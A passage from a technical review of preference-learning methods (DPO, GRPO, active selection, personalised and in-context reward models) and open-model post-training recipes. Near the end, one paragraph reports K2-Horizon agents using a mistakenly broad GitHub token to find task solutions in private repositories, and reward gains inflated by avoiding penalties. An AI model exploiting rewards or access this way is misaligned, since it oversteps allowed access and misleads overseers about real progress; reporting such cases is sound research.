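HyPO's win rates on summaries were still below PPO's in comparable experiments. Song and colleagues conclude that coverage may not explain all of PPO's advantage and suggest that a separate reward model may also generalise better. HyPO needs extra computation to generate responses, but it still needs no reward model or value function.

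### Adding a likelihood term

A simpler remedy is to add the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen response, as SLiC-HF and contrastive preference optimization do. This pushes the chosen response's probability back up when it falls. NCA has a similar effect because it gives each response its own target. IPO only limits the gap between the two responses, and Razin and colleagues found the same displacement with IPO as with DPO.

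In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, a likelihood term stopped the fall in refusals, but removing similar pairs worked better. When they kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, the models refused more often than with the likelihood term. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but the refusal rate fell when they kept more. The removed pairs mostly contained two refusals or two harmful answers, so they provided little information about whether to refuse. Discarding 85% or more of a dataset is easier to justify for this narrow goal than for general helpfulness, where developers often want to teach small differences between good answers.

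Gopalan and colleagues included DPOP, a version of DPO designed to keep chosen responses likely, in their test. After training on UltraFeedback, DPOP scored 32.6% on MMLU-Pro, above DPO's 27.1% but below AuxDPO's 39.3%. A likelihood term can make the policy worse when the best response is missing from the data. If C is the best response but the dataset compares only A and B, the term keeps probability on B that the ideal policy would give to C.

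### GRPO as a contrastive method

GRPO can look mathematically equivalent to DPO. If GRPO samples two responses and one scores higher, their advantages are 1 and −1, however large the difference in score. Apart from the effects of the KL penalty and the limit on step size, the update raises the log-probability of the better response and lowers that of the worse one, using the same gradient terms as DPO. With larger groups, GRPO compares each response's score with the group's average.

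The two updates still differ in strength. DPO's update weakens as the implicit rewards come to rank the pair correctly, whereas GRPO's update has the same strength each time. GRPO also samples from the current policy, so a bad response has less effect as it becomes rarer. Offline DPO keeps training on the same pairs, however unlikely the policy has made them.

Experiments do not support treating GRPO and offline DPO as interchangeable. In Li's tests on school mathematics, one version of GRPO beat DPO and two others did worse, while Karouzos and colleagues found DPO well ahead on Reddit summaries. But these studies also gave the two methods different data. Both methods did well when Spangher and colleagues trained them online, so they may be more similar when DPO also learns from fresh samples.

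### What comparisons can identify

All these explanations assume that people's choices come from a true reward. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) ask what we can learn from comparisons if that assumption is false. With unlimited comparisons, we can still learn the probability that people prefer one response to another for a given prompt, provided the dataset compares the two. They call these probabilities the conditional preference distribution.

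Bradley–Terry scores cannot always reproduce these probabilities. No scores fit a cycle, such as one in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 73% of the time.

One way of collecting data guarantees that the Bradley–Terry model fits. If a developer draws the chosen response from one source and the rejected response from another, independently for each prompt, the score is

$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{p_{\text{chosen}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{rejected}}(y\mid x)}$$

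Noise-contrastive estimation learns this ratio. If a developer takes the chosen responses from a strong model and the rejected ones from a weak model, a response that the strong model is ten times as likely to write has a score of 2.3, the natural log of 10. The score measures which model probably wrote the response, so it rewards the strong model's style as well as its better answers. A perfect fit to the Bradley–Terry model therefore doesn't show that the score measures quality.

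Pukdee and colleagues prove that when no scores fit the preferences perfectly, training finds the closest Bradley–Terry approximation, weighting each pair by how often the dataset compares it. Gopalan and colleagues have a similar result, but here the preferences themselves prevent a perfect fit, so a larger network would not help. Reward models and DPO both have this problem, because they minimise the same loss.

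Training on equal numbers of all three comparisons in the cycle gives A, B and C the same score. If the dataset has no comparisons between C and A, scores of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C fit it perfectly. These scores predict that A beats C 88% of the time, although people prefer C 73% of the time. This error does not affect the training loss.

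## Choosing comparisons and adapting to individuals, 2024 to 2026

Human labels are expensive, and what a model learns depends on which pairs people compare, so developers have good reason to choose the pairs carefully. A posterior over rewards can help in two ways that a single best estimate can't. It can help developers choose pairs by distinguishing those that divide people evenly from those the model has no information about. It can also help a model adapt to one person by starting from what people in general prefer and updating on a few of that person's choices.

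### Information gain

Suppose a reward model predicts that one response beats another half the time. People may really be split, in which case another label teaches the model little. Or the model may never have seen anything like these responses, and a label would teach it a lot. Information gain, the usual Bayesian measure of a question's value, separates the two cases. It is the amount by which a label should reduce uncertainty about the model's weights θ:

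$$U = H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p_\theta]\big) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p_\theta)\big]$$

Here p_θ is the probability of the preference under weights θ, and the averages are taken over the posterior. H is the entropy of a two-way outcome. It is one bit at a probability of 0.5 and zero at 0 or 1. If all plausible weights give 0.5, both terms are one bit and the gain is zero. If half of them give 0.9 and half give 0.1, the average is still 0.5, but the second term falls to 0.47 bits and the gain is 0.53 bits.

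*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) uses a simpler rule, which treats the pairs with the smallest reward differences as the most ambiguous and so the most informative. The paper claims the first guarantee for this problem in which the number of labels needed depends on the difficulty of the particular case rather than the worst case. Information gain only partly supports the rule. If the score gap has a small posterior variance v, the gain is roughly ½p(1−p)v. With equal variances, labeling a tied pair therefore gives about 5.5 times as much information as labeling a pair with an estimated gap of 3. But if a pair is already known to be tied, v is zero and labeling it gives no information.

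In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) used information gain to choose pairs from the human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. They approximated the posterior with an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen language model. On Reddit summaries, choosing pairs by information gain was no better than choosing them at random, as Gleave and Irving had also found in 2022. The result was the same with larger language models of 70 and 140 billion parameters.

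Melo and colleagues blame the practice of sending out comparisons for labelling in large batches, because the formula scores each pair as if it were the only one. Several near-copies of an informative pair can then all score highly, although labelling one would make the others much less useful. In their tests, only about 70% of the prompts in a batch chosen by information gain were distinct.

Their method, BAL-PM, adds a second score that favours prompts whose internal representations in the language model differ from those of prompts already chosen. It needed 33% fewer labels than random choice to predict preferences equally well on Reddit posts, and 68% fewer on news articles, which were not in the training data. Melo and colleagues report that both scores contribute to the result. However, the Reddit pool has only about 14,000 distinct prompts across about 93,000 comparisons, so avoiding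 repetition is unusually valuable there. The researchers measured how well the model predicted human choices and did not train a policy.

### Bayesian RLHF

Selecting comparisons by information gain gives equal weight to all knowledge about preferences, but a developer mostly needs to know which of the good responses is best. Thompson sampling focuses on finding that response by drawing one set of weights from the posterior and picking the response that scores highest under them. Suppose response P has an estimated score of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and Q has an estimated score of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1.5. If their errors are independent, Thompson sampling picks Q 38% of the time. If more labels reduce both standard deviations to 0.2 without changing the estimated scores, it picks Q 4% of the time.

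A comparison needs two responses, so *dueling* Thompson sampling also has to choose a rival. Cercola and colleagues built their Bayesian RLHF system around two ways of doing this. In "Sparring" mode, the rival is drawn at random from the candidates, with higher-scoring ones more likely. In "MaxVar" mode, it is the candidate whose chance of losing to the first response is most uncertain. A mixing weight α combines the two:

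$$J_\alpha(y') = \alpha\,\tilde S_{\text{spar}}(y') + (1-\alpha)\,\tilde S_{\text{var}}(y')$$

The tildes mark scores rescaled to mean zero and standard deviation one across the candidates. At α = 1 only Sparring counts, and at α = 0 only MaxVar does.

The posterior comes from a Laplace approximation, as in Laplace-LoRA, but it covers only the reward model's final layer, which has about 512 weights, few enough to compute the curvature exactly. MaxVar uses the variance of the win probability, which depends on the gap between two scores, so it avoids the exaggerated uncertainty that comes from considering scores individually. But training adjusted about 6 million weights in the language-model experiment, and the posterior treats nearly all of them as certain.

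In that experiment, the policy and the reward model were based on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The policy generated responses to prompts from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, and another reward model, PairRM, replaced human annotators. The table shows how often the trained reward model agreed with PairRM on new prompts.

| Choice of pairs | 1,400 labels, mean of three runs | 3,500 labels, one run |
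|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.1% | 54.9% |
| α = 0 (MaxVar) | 59.6% | 58.7% |
| α = 0.2 | 58.5% | 58.9% |
| α = 0.5 | 59.7% | 61.6% |
| α = 0.8 | 57.7% | 61.5% |
| α = 1 (Sparring) | 59.3% | 63.5% |

Cercola and colleagues claim improvements of 6% in the first test and 14% in the second, or 3.6 and 8.6 percentage points. The second test used 1,000 prompts instead of 500, but the 14% is an unreliable estimate because it comes from a single run in which random choice did worse than it had with fewer than half as many labels.

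The paper names α = 0.5 as the best setting in the first test and α = 1 in the second. Its explanation is that exploration matters less once the reward model has more data. The results are too noisy to support this. In the first test, the accuracies for α = 0, 0.5 and 1 are within 0.4 points of one another, while the standard deviation between runs at α = 0.5 was 1.4 points. The second test has only one run per setting. The advantage over random choice is better supported, since every setting beat random choice in both tests.

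Even so, the best accuracy was 63.5% on a task where guessing gives 50%, and Cercola and colleagues did not evaluate the resulting policy. They leave tests of full policy training with human raters to future work.

### A null result against random choice

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did test trained policies, using online DPO and a selection loop like the one in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024). In that loop, the current policy answers a large batch of prompts, a formula ranks the pairs of answers, and only the top-ranked pairs are labelled. The policy then trains on these pairs, and the cycle repeats until the labelling budget runs out.

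Oh and colleagues trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters for harmlessness, helpfulness and instruction-following. They used several reward models and versions of GPT-5 as labellers and judges. Actively selecting pairs did not consistently improve win rate over choosing them at random, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. Oh and colleagues suggest that a policy's own samples are already so informative that choosing among them adds little.

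Active selection seemed to protect one model from collapse. When Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness on random pairs, its average score on seven standard benchmarks fell by 9.6 points with one labeller and 12.4 with another. With active selection, the score hardly changed. The standard deviations for random selection were 14 to 16 points, so a few failed runs probably account for the average drop. The effect was much smaller for Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, and the paper's abstract plays down the benefit.

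The experiment is weaker evidence against Bayesian selection in particular. Its selection method first keeps the prompts on which the policy's responses have the highest entropy, then the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. Neither step uses a posterior over preferences. A policy can have high entropy on a prompt because many answers are equally good, and choosing large gaps is the opposite of looking for near-ties. Large gaps can be useful if the policy has ranked the pair wrongly, because DPO then makes a large update, but most of the policy's confident rankings may be right. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one selection method and no model above 7 billion parameters.

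### PILAF

PILAF, the sampler that Shi and colleagues used in their analysis of online DPO, changes which responses the policy writes instead of choosing among them afterwards. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, introduced it as a way to get more from each label without a posterior. Half of the pairs come from the current policy π. The other half use two altered policies, one pushed further from the reference policy and one pulled back towards it:

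$$\pi_+ \propto \pi\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\beta},\qquad \pi_- \propto \pi\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{-\beta}$$

Suppose the policy in the three-response example has reached its optimum at β = 1, where C has probability 0.53. Then π₊ gives C probability 0.80, and π₋, which equals the reference policy, gives it 0.20. For real text, PILAF applies the formulas one token at a time.

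The theory behind PILAF gives a criterion close to information gain. Feng and colleagues show that a comparison is most informative when the responses are similar in quality but would change the model's weights in very different ways. The first condition makes p(1−p) large. The second tends to make the variance of the gap large, but a Bayesian method would also account for which weights the data have already determined.

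Feng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on Helpful and Harmless prompts with β = 0.1. A reward model supplied the labels and scored the final policies. In iterative DPO, the policy generates a large set of responses before each round of training, while in online DPO it generates new ones at every step. "Best of eight" takes eight responses and compares the two with the highest and lowest implicit rewards.

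| Setting and sampler | Reward | KL divergence | Reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative, current policy | −10.16 | 35.2 | −13.68 |
| Iterative, best of eight | −10.13 | 32.4 | −13.37 |
| Iterative, PILAF | −9.80 | 25.0 | −12.30 |
| Online, current policy | −4.96 | 21.5 | −7.11 |
| Online, best of eight | −5.54 | 12.4 | −6.77 |
| Online, PILAF | −4.88 | 15.4 | −6.42 |

In iterative DPO, PILAF matched the other samplers' final rewards with about 40% less training and labelling. Generating each pair takes about 1.5 times as much computation as ordinary sampling, but this is a small addition to the expense of human labelling. In online DPO, PILAF reached almost the same reward as ordinary sampling while staying closer to the reference policy. The labels came from a model that followed the Bradley–Terry assumption exactly, as PILAF's theory requires, so human labels would be a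 harder test.

### Variational preference learning

The methods so far fit one reward function for all users. Distributional preference learning can predict that users will disagree about a response, but not which side a given user will take. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, by Poddar, Wan and colleagues, gives each user a hidden variable z, a list of numbers that summarises how that user's preferences differ from others'. The reward becomes r(x, y, z), so the same response can score highly for one user and poorly for another.

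Suppose half of users choose detailed answers 90% of the time, and the other half choose them 10% of the time. A new user has a 50% chance of choosing the detailed answer. If they choose it, the probability that they belong to the first group rises to 90%, and the chance that they choose detail again is 82%. After a second detailed choice, that chance rises to 89%. A reward model without z would still predict 50%.

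Variational preference learning (VPL) replaces the two groups with a continuous z and learns what its values mean. One network, the encoder, reads several comparisons D_h from user h and outputs a Gaussian distribution q(z | D_h). Another, the decoder, predicts rewards from the prompt, the response and a sample of z. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w,z)-r(x,y_l,z)\big)\Big]-\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid D_h)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

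The first term rewards correct predictions of the user's choices. The second, weighted by κ, keeps q close to the prior p(z), a standard Gaussian, so that a few comparisons do not produce an extreme estimate of z. Unlike the hidden variables in VRM, which describe the prompt and response, z describes the user. The only extra data VPL needs is a record of which comparisons came from the same person; it does not need the person's age, background or group.

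The scale of the learned rewards can vary widely between users, which makes it hard to train one policy for everyone. Poddar and colleagues therefore convert the rewards to a bounded scale, based on how often a response would be preferred to others, and give the policy z as an extra input. The system can also use the posterior over z to choose the most informative questions for a new user, which greatly reduced the number of questions needed in simulated control tasks. They report that VPL predicted preferences on language data 10% to 25% better than earlier methods.

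### When the model ignores the user

VPL can fail without any obvious sign. In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) found that the decoder sometimes ignores z, which turns the system back into a single reward model. Researchers call this posterior collapse in other variational models. In a simple dataset about pets, the encoder separated users with different tastes. In a more varied dataset, where users cared about different qualities such as honesty or helpfulness, it put them all in one cluster.

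Kim and Kim suggest two causes. A user's noisy choices between long texts are hard to compress into a short list of numbers, so z is unreliable early in training. The decoder also sees the whole prompt and response, and can predict most choices from them without z. The training objective then makes the problem worse, because once the decoder ignores z, the encoder can reduce the KL penalty to zero by outputting the prior for every user.

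Kim and Kim detect collapse by reversing all of a user's choices and running the encoder again. In a working model, the mean of z changes sign and its variance stays the same, whereas in a collapsed model neither changes. On the pets data, a model based on Llama-3.2-3B passed this test but one based on the larger Llama-3.1-8B failed, so a stronger base model doesn't prevent collapse and may encourage it.

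Their remedy, swap-guided preference learning, adds a loss term that rewards this change of sign. It also allows the distribution of z to be more complex than a Gaussian and adjusts how strongly z affects the reward. They report less collapse and more accurate predictions. One weakness is that a user who reversed every choice would also prefer wrong answers to right ones. The extra term therefore trains the encoder partly on users who do not exist, and some of z may be used to encode preferences that everyone shares.

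Some implementations of VPL also discard the uncertainty. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) implements VPL as a baseline, sampling z during training but setting the variance to zero during evaluation. A user with two recorded comparisons and a user with two hundred then each get a single estimate of z, with no indication that the first estimate is much less certain.

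### In-context reward modelling

*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) removes the separate encoder. Its variational in-context reward model (ICRM) takes a few labelled comparisons as part of its input and evaluates a new pair by the standard they imply. Changing these comparisons changes the standard without further training.

ICRM describes its belief about a pair with a beta distribution, which covers probabilities between 0 and 1. For each response, the network outputs a utility u and a confidence s. For a chosen response w and a rejected response l, these give a mean μ and a concentration τ:

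$$\mu=\sigma(u_w-u_l),\qquad \tau=\log(1+e^{s_w})+\log(1+e^{s_l})+1$$

The mean is the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability that w is preferred. The distribution is q = Beta(μτ, (1−μ)τ), which becomes narrower as τ grows. The loss on one comparison is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}_{p\sim q}[\log p]+\lambda_N\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,\mathrm{Beta}(\alpha_0,\beta_0)\big),\qquad \lambda_N=\frac{\lambda}{N}$$

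where p is the unknown preference probability and N is the number of demonstrations. The first term favours high values of p, since w was chosen. The second pulls q towards a fixed prior, for which Hong and colleagues use the uniform distribution, Beta(1, 1).

They prove that this loss has a single minimum. Apart from a constant, the two terms add up to λ_N times the KL divergence between q and a distribution proportional to the prior times p^(1/λ_N). That distribution is also a beta distribution, so the best q matches it exactly:

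$$q^*=\mathrm{Beta}\Big(\alpha_0+\frac{1}{\lambda_N},\;\beta_0\Big)$$

The table gives the result for a uniform prior. The last three rows use λ = 0.1, which worked best in their experiments.

| KL weight λ_N | Best distribution | Mean | Utility gap | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beta(2, 1) | 0.67 | 0.69 | 3 |
| 0.1 (one demonstration) | Beta(11, 1) | 0.92 | 2.40 | 12 |
| 0.0125 (eight) | Beta(81, 1) | 0.988 | 4.39 | 82 |
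| 0.00625 (sixteen) | Beta(161, 1) | 0.994 | 5.08 | 162 |

Like IPO, and unlike an ordinary reward model, ICRM has a finite optimal utility gap even for a pair labelled only once. Hong and colleagues say this guarantees protection against over-optimisation, but the theorem limits the gap only on training pairs. A policy can still produce new responses that the reward model overrates, and IPO's finite target did not prevent over-optimisation.

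### How Bayesian ICRM is

When the KL weight λ_N is 1, the optimum is exactly the posterior that Bayes' rule gives for a uniform prior and one preference label. At any other weight, the label counts 1/λ_N times. With sixteen demonstrations and λ = 0.1, λ_N is 1/160, so one label has the same effect as 160 identical labels.

Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the correct prior should depend on the demonstrations, but it is too complicated to compute, so they use a uniform prior regardless. The demonstrations therefore do not enter through Bayes' rule either. The network learns to use them only because they help it predict the label.

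As a result, there is little for the confidence output to learn. Suppose 73% of labels favour C over B for a certain pair and set of demonstrations. With λ_N = 0.1, the average loss is lowest at Beta(8.3, 3.7), which has a mean of 0.69 and a concentration of 12. If all the labels favoured C, the mean would be 0.92, but the concentration would still be 12, whether there were ten labels or ten thousand. The mean can adapt to the evidence, but the ideal concentration depends only on the number of demonstrations, so sixteen irrelevant or contradictory demonstrations should produce the same confidence as sixteen clear ones.

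A real network will not reach this optimum exactly, so its confidence may still vary in useful ways, but the loss does not train it to vary that way. ICRM is therefore better described as a reward model with a Bayesian-style penalty than as one that weighs evidence by Bayes' rule.

### Results with demonstrations

Hong and colleagues trained ICRM from Qwen3-4B with up to 16 demonstrations per example. On RM-Bench, which tests reward models on ordinary preferences in chat, safety, coding and mathematics, ICRM's accuracy rose from 60.5% with one demonstration to 67.6% with eight and 70.8% with 64. It needed 64 demonstrations to match a standard, fixed Bradley–Terry model, which scored 70.2% with none and 67.8% with 64.

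ICRM is most useful for following unusual standards. Given demonstrations in which harmful or dishonest responses were preferred, it followed the reversed standard with up to 89% accuracy, which a fixed reward model cannot do. Hong and colleagues warn that people could misuse this ability.

They also tested whether ICRM's choices match the mix of labels in its demonstrations. If 30% of the demonstrations had reversed labels, they wanted ICRM to follow the reversed preference on 30% of new pairs about moral dilemmas. The average difference from this target was 0.099 with eight demonstrations and 0.076 with 64, smaller than for a Qwen3-4B model prompted to act as a judge. They call this calibration, but the term usually means something different. If 30% of the labels were mistakes, it would be best to follow the majority on every pair, and only the stated probability should reflect the 30%.

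In a similar test on safety data, nearly all of ICRM's improvement came from the KL penalty, and the beta distribution alone made almost no difference. With 32 demonstrations, the error was 0.26 for a Bradley–Terry model trained with demonstrations, 0.25 for ICRM without the penalty, 0.14 with a constant penalty and 0.10 with the penalty that shrinks as demonstrations are added.

Finally, Hong and colleagues used ICRM as the reward for training a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on mathematics with GRPO. They gave ICRM eight pairs of correct and incorrect solutions as examples. The table gives the trained model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems.

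| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 37.2% |
| Checking the final answer | 50.4% |
| Bradley–Terry reward model | 51.4% |
| ICRM, λ = 0.5 | 50.2% |
| ICRM, λ = 0.1 | 53.8% |

ICRM's lead of 2.4 points over the Bradley–Terry model is small, since each score on a test of this size has a sampling error of about two points. ICRM also scored lower than the Bradley–Terry model at the other setting of λ. ICRM was given eight examples of what counts as correct, although the Bradley–Terry model was twice as large.

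The reward is hard to justify in Bayesian terms. It multiplies each response's utility by a confidence factor, but only differences in utility have meaning in the model. Suppose two responses have utilities of 1 and 2 and confidence factors of 3 and 1. Their rewards are 3 and 2, so the first ranks higher. Subtracting 3 from both utilities changes no predicted preference, but the rewards become −6 and −1, so the second now ranks higher.

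## What developers of released models have used, 2023 to 2026

Some developers publish a model's full sequence of training stages in a technical report, and a few also publish experiments in which they remove or replace a stage. Closed developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose too little for anyone to count how many use each method, so the evidence comes almost entirely from models with public weights.

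### The spread of DPO

Lambert credits Zephyr-β, which Hugging Face released in October 2023, five months after the DPO paper, with starting the adoption of DPO. He lists Meta's Llama 3 Instruct, Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, and the Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 2 and Tülu 3 among the models that followed. He attributes the adoption to DPO's simplicity, which lets a team quickly try many versions of its data. He thinks the data and the starting model matter far more than the algorithm, so a slightly worse algorithm is acceptable. For most of these models, he is interpreting the developers' reasons as an outsider, but he is the first author of the Tülu 3 report.

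The preferences in these recipes often came from language models instead of people. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers of Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 collected responses from a varied pool of models and had a language model judge them.

### Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards

OLMo 2, also from the Allen Institute, had another stage after DPO, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A program checks each response, for example by comparing a final answer with the known one or by running code against test cases, so no reward model is needed to estimate what people would prefer. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that this stage improved benchmark scores at both model sizes it compares.

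OLMo 2's recipe is hard to repeat exactly, even though the model is one of the most openly documented. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes a new run of OLMo 2's post-training, with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and two RLVR stages. The Allen Institute's RLVR experiments have learning rates of 7 × 10⁻⁷ and 9 × 10⁻⁷ in their names, but its published commands use 5 × 10⁻⁷. The logged settings that would resolve the difference are not public.

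Olmo 3 has models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. The "Think" versions write out their reasoning before answering, and the "Instruct" versions answer directly. Both go through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The last stage uses a modified GRPO, which discards any group of responses with identical scores and samples another in its place.

Ettinger and colleagues also removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation, because it gives extra weight to very hard and very easy problems. The division multiplies the advantages by 3.0 if one of eight responses is correct, but by only 2.0 if four are. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on six open models of 0.9 to 375 billion parameters, keeps the division.

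Both teams left out the KL penalty, so they no longer optimise the objective from which DPO was derived. Korbak and colleagues had considered the penalty necessary to prevent distribution collapse. Ettinger and colleagues report that removing it caused neither over-optimisation nor instability. When they trained only on instructions with checkable constraints, scores on those instructions rose, but scores on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat, fell. Training on a mixture of domains prevented the fall.

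The K2-Horizon team added a bonus for randomness when training two of its specialised models, to keep their outputs from becoming too uniform. The team's smallest model lost variety in its outputs during mathematics training. The lack of a penalty may not have been the cause, since the team had transferred the training recipe from an earlier checkpoint.

A policy can exploit a verifiable reward too. The K2-Horizon team put a GitHub access token in its agents' working environments. The token mistakenly also gave access to the team's private repositories, where agents found solutions to their tasks. A rising reward can also exaggerate progress. For a model trained on office-style tasks, the reward rose from 58.9% to 80.2%, while the task score rose from 69.3% to 80.3%. About half of the gain in reward came from avoiding penalties for faulty tool calls.

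### Why Olmo 3 kept DPO

Ettinger and colleagues say that by 2025 most developers of open reasoning models were leaving out preference training, and they name Hugging Face's SmolLM3 as an exception. They kept DPO in their own training because their model, already fine-tuned on more than two million examples, got worse when they fine-tuned it further on another strong model's reasoning.

Their preference pairs came from a method called delta learning. For each prompt, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen response and the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. No person or model judged the pair. The analysis by Pukdee and colleagues implies that such pairs also reward the stronger model's style, so the method relies on the two models differing mainly in ability.

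To test whether the contrast mattered, Ettinger and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model in two ways. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone lowered all ten of its benchmark scores, and their average fell from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO, which paired the same chosen responses with rejected ones, raised the average to 72.9. It improved seven scores, mostly in mathematics, reasoning and programming, but lowered the instruction-following score by 4.5 points. This is good evidence that the rejected responses carried useful information, as they had in SLiC-HF.

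Another experiment tested whether a DPO stage was still useful before reinforcement learning. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions with checkable constraints.

| Training of the 7B Think model | Average of ten tests | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 70.1 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
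| Fine-tuning and DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| Fine-tuning and RLVR | 71.9 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| Fine-tuning, DPO and RLVR | 74.1 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

After reinforcement learning, the model previously trained with DPO scored 2.2 points higher on average than the one trained without it. Ettinger and colleagues state that the model without DPO never scored higher, but it led by half a point on IFEval. They also found that the DPO model was more likely to solve an AIME problem at least once in up to 32 attempts. This matters for the reinforcement learning that follows, which can only reinforce correct answers that the policy sometimes produces.

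The advantage may be smaller than it appears in the table. Each figure comes from a single run. The team had used its benchmark suite to choose DPO's learning rate and dataset size, but reinforcement learning was too expensive to search as widely. The runs in the table also stopped after 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. A longer run might have reduced the difference, since the 32-billion-parameter Think model was still improving when its developers stopped at 2,300 steps.

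Ettinger's team included Lambert and Ivison, who had both reported that reinforcement learning slightly outperforms DPO. Olmo 3 uses DPO to prepare for reinforcement learning, not to replace it, which is consistent with those findings. DPO also takes relatively little compute, whereas during reinforcement learning, generating responses took about five times as much compute as updating the model for the 32-billion-parameter Think model, and about fourteen times as much for the smaller one.

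### What made the preference pairs useful

For the Instruct models, Ettinger and colleagues tried to improve on OLMo 2's preference data by generating the responses with newer models and using a newer judge. The table gives the average score over nine benchmarks for a 7-billion-parameter model trained with DPO on each dataset.

| Preference data | Average |
|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned model) | 51.9 |
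| OLMo 2 data | 55.5 |
| Newer judge and newer models | 55.4 |
| The same, with responses from weak models added | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst response always rejected | 57.4 |
| Delta learning | 57.6 |
| Delta learning and judged pairs | 60.4 |

Better models alone brought no improvement. The researchers suspect that all the responses had become so good that the chosen and rejected ones hardly differed. To fix this, they made the rejected responses worse.

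PILAF is designed to learn an unknown reward from labels, and in its theory a comparison is most informative when the two responses are similar in quality. Delta learning starts from the assumption that the larger model's response is better, so its result may not contradict that theory, though it seems to. The result fits better with an experiment by Razin and colleagues, in which removing pairs of similar responses stopped DPO from weakening a model's refusals.

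Scores on AlpacaEval and on logic puzzles stopped improving at about 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs, so the team treated dataset size as a hyperparameter to tune, which works as a form of early stopping.

Larger models also write longer answers, so delta learning can teach a model to be wordy. In a fifth of the pairs, the chosen response was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one. For the chat data, Ettinger and colleagues kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 100 tokens. This lowered some mathematics scores after DPO, but the model did better after reinforcement learning, perhaps because shorter reasoning fitted more easily within the 8,000-token limit. They also report that the shorter answers were more usable, based only on informal internal tests.

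In the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model, DPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 42.2% to 69.7% and the AIME 2025 score from 8.2% to 23.3%. Reinforcement learning then raised the AIME score to 57.9% but lowered the AlpacaEval win rate to 59.8%. A developer who cares mostly about chat could reasonably prefer the DPO version.

### Recipes built around reinforcement learning

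Other developers have gone from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning without describing a contrastive stage in between. *Kimi K2* (2025), from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, describes a large effort to synthesise examples of tool use, followed by reinforcement learning in real and simulated environments. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) extends reinforcement learning to text and images together. *Kimi K3* (2026), which covers a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, again presents reinforcement learning as the main part of post-training.

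Third-party notes on the *Kimi K3* report list three stages: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning of nine expert models, and distillation of the experts into one model. The experts differ in subject and reasoning effort. In this kind of distillation, the final model writes its own responses and learns to match the experts' probabilities on them. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) outlines a similar process with two experts, one for agent tasks and one for alignment. Each gets a short round of fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Such outlines can omit a short stage, so they are weaker evidence than a full recipe.

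*K2-Horizon* gives a full training recipe that does not include DPO. For the largest model, the team used reinforcement learning to train five experts, one each for search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction-following. It then combined their weights, which took a few minutes, and used supervised fine-tuning to correct remaining weaknesses. The team says it chose this approach so that different groups could train experts on different computers, and so that progress in one domain would not come at the expense of another during training.

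Merging preserved most of what the experts had learned. On a test of banking tasks, the base model scored 11.0%, the tool-use expert 24.0% and the merged model 19.5%. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, the merged model scored 68.1%, above the search expert's 62.5%. These figures support merging, but the team did not report results for a version with DPO, so they don't show whether a contrastive stage would have helped.

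The recipe for the 3.7- and 7-billion-parameter models uses preference pairs again at the end, for a much narrower purpose than teaching a model what people like. Long training on agent tasks had made these models prone to repeating themselves endlessly. The team collected examples from the models' own looping outputs and trained on preference pairs with a method called final token preference optimization (FTPO). According to the report, this almost entirely removed the loops and left standard benchmark scores unchanged.

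| Model | Order of post-training stages | Contrastive stage |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | Fine-tuning, DPO, RLVR | Before reinforcement learning |
| Olmo 3 | Fine-tuning, DPO, reinforcement learning | Before reinforcement learning |
| Kimi K3 | Fine-tuning, nine RL experts, distillation | None in the outline |
| Beam | Two experts (fine-tuning, then RL), distillation | None in the outline |
| K2-Horizon 375B | Five RL experts, merging, fine-tuning | None |
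| K2-Horizon 3.7B and 7B | RL experts, merging, fine-tuning, FTPO | Last, to stop repetition |
| K2-Horizon 32B and 36B | Fine-tuning | None |

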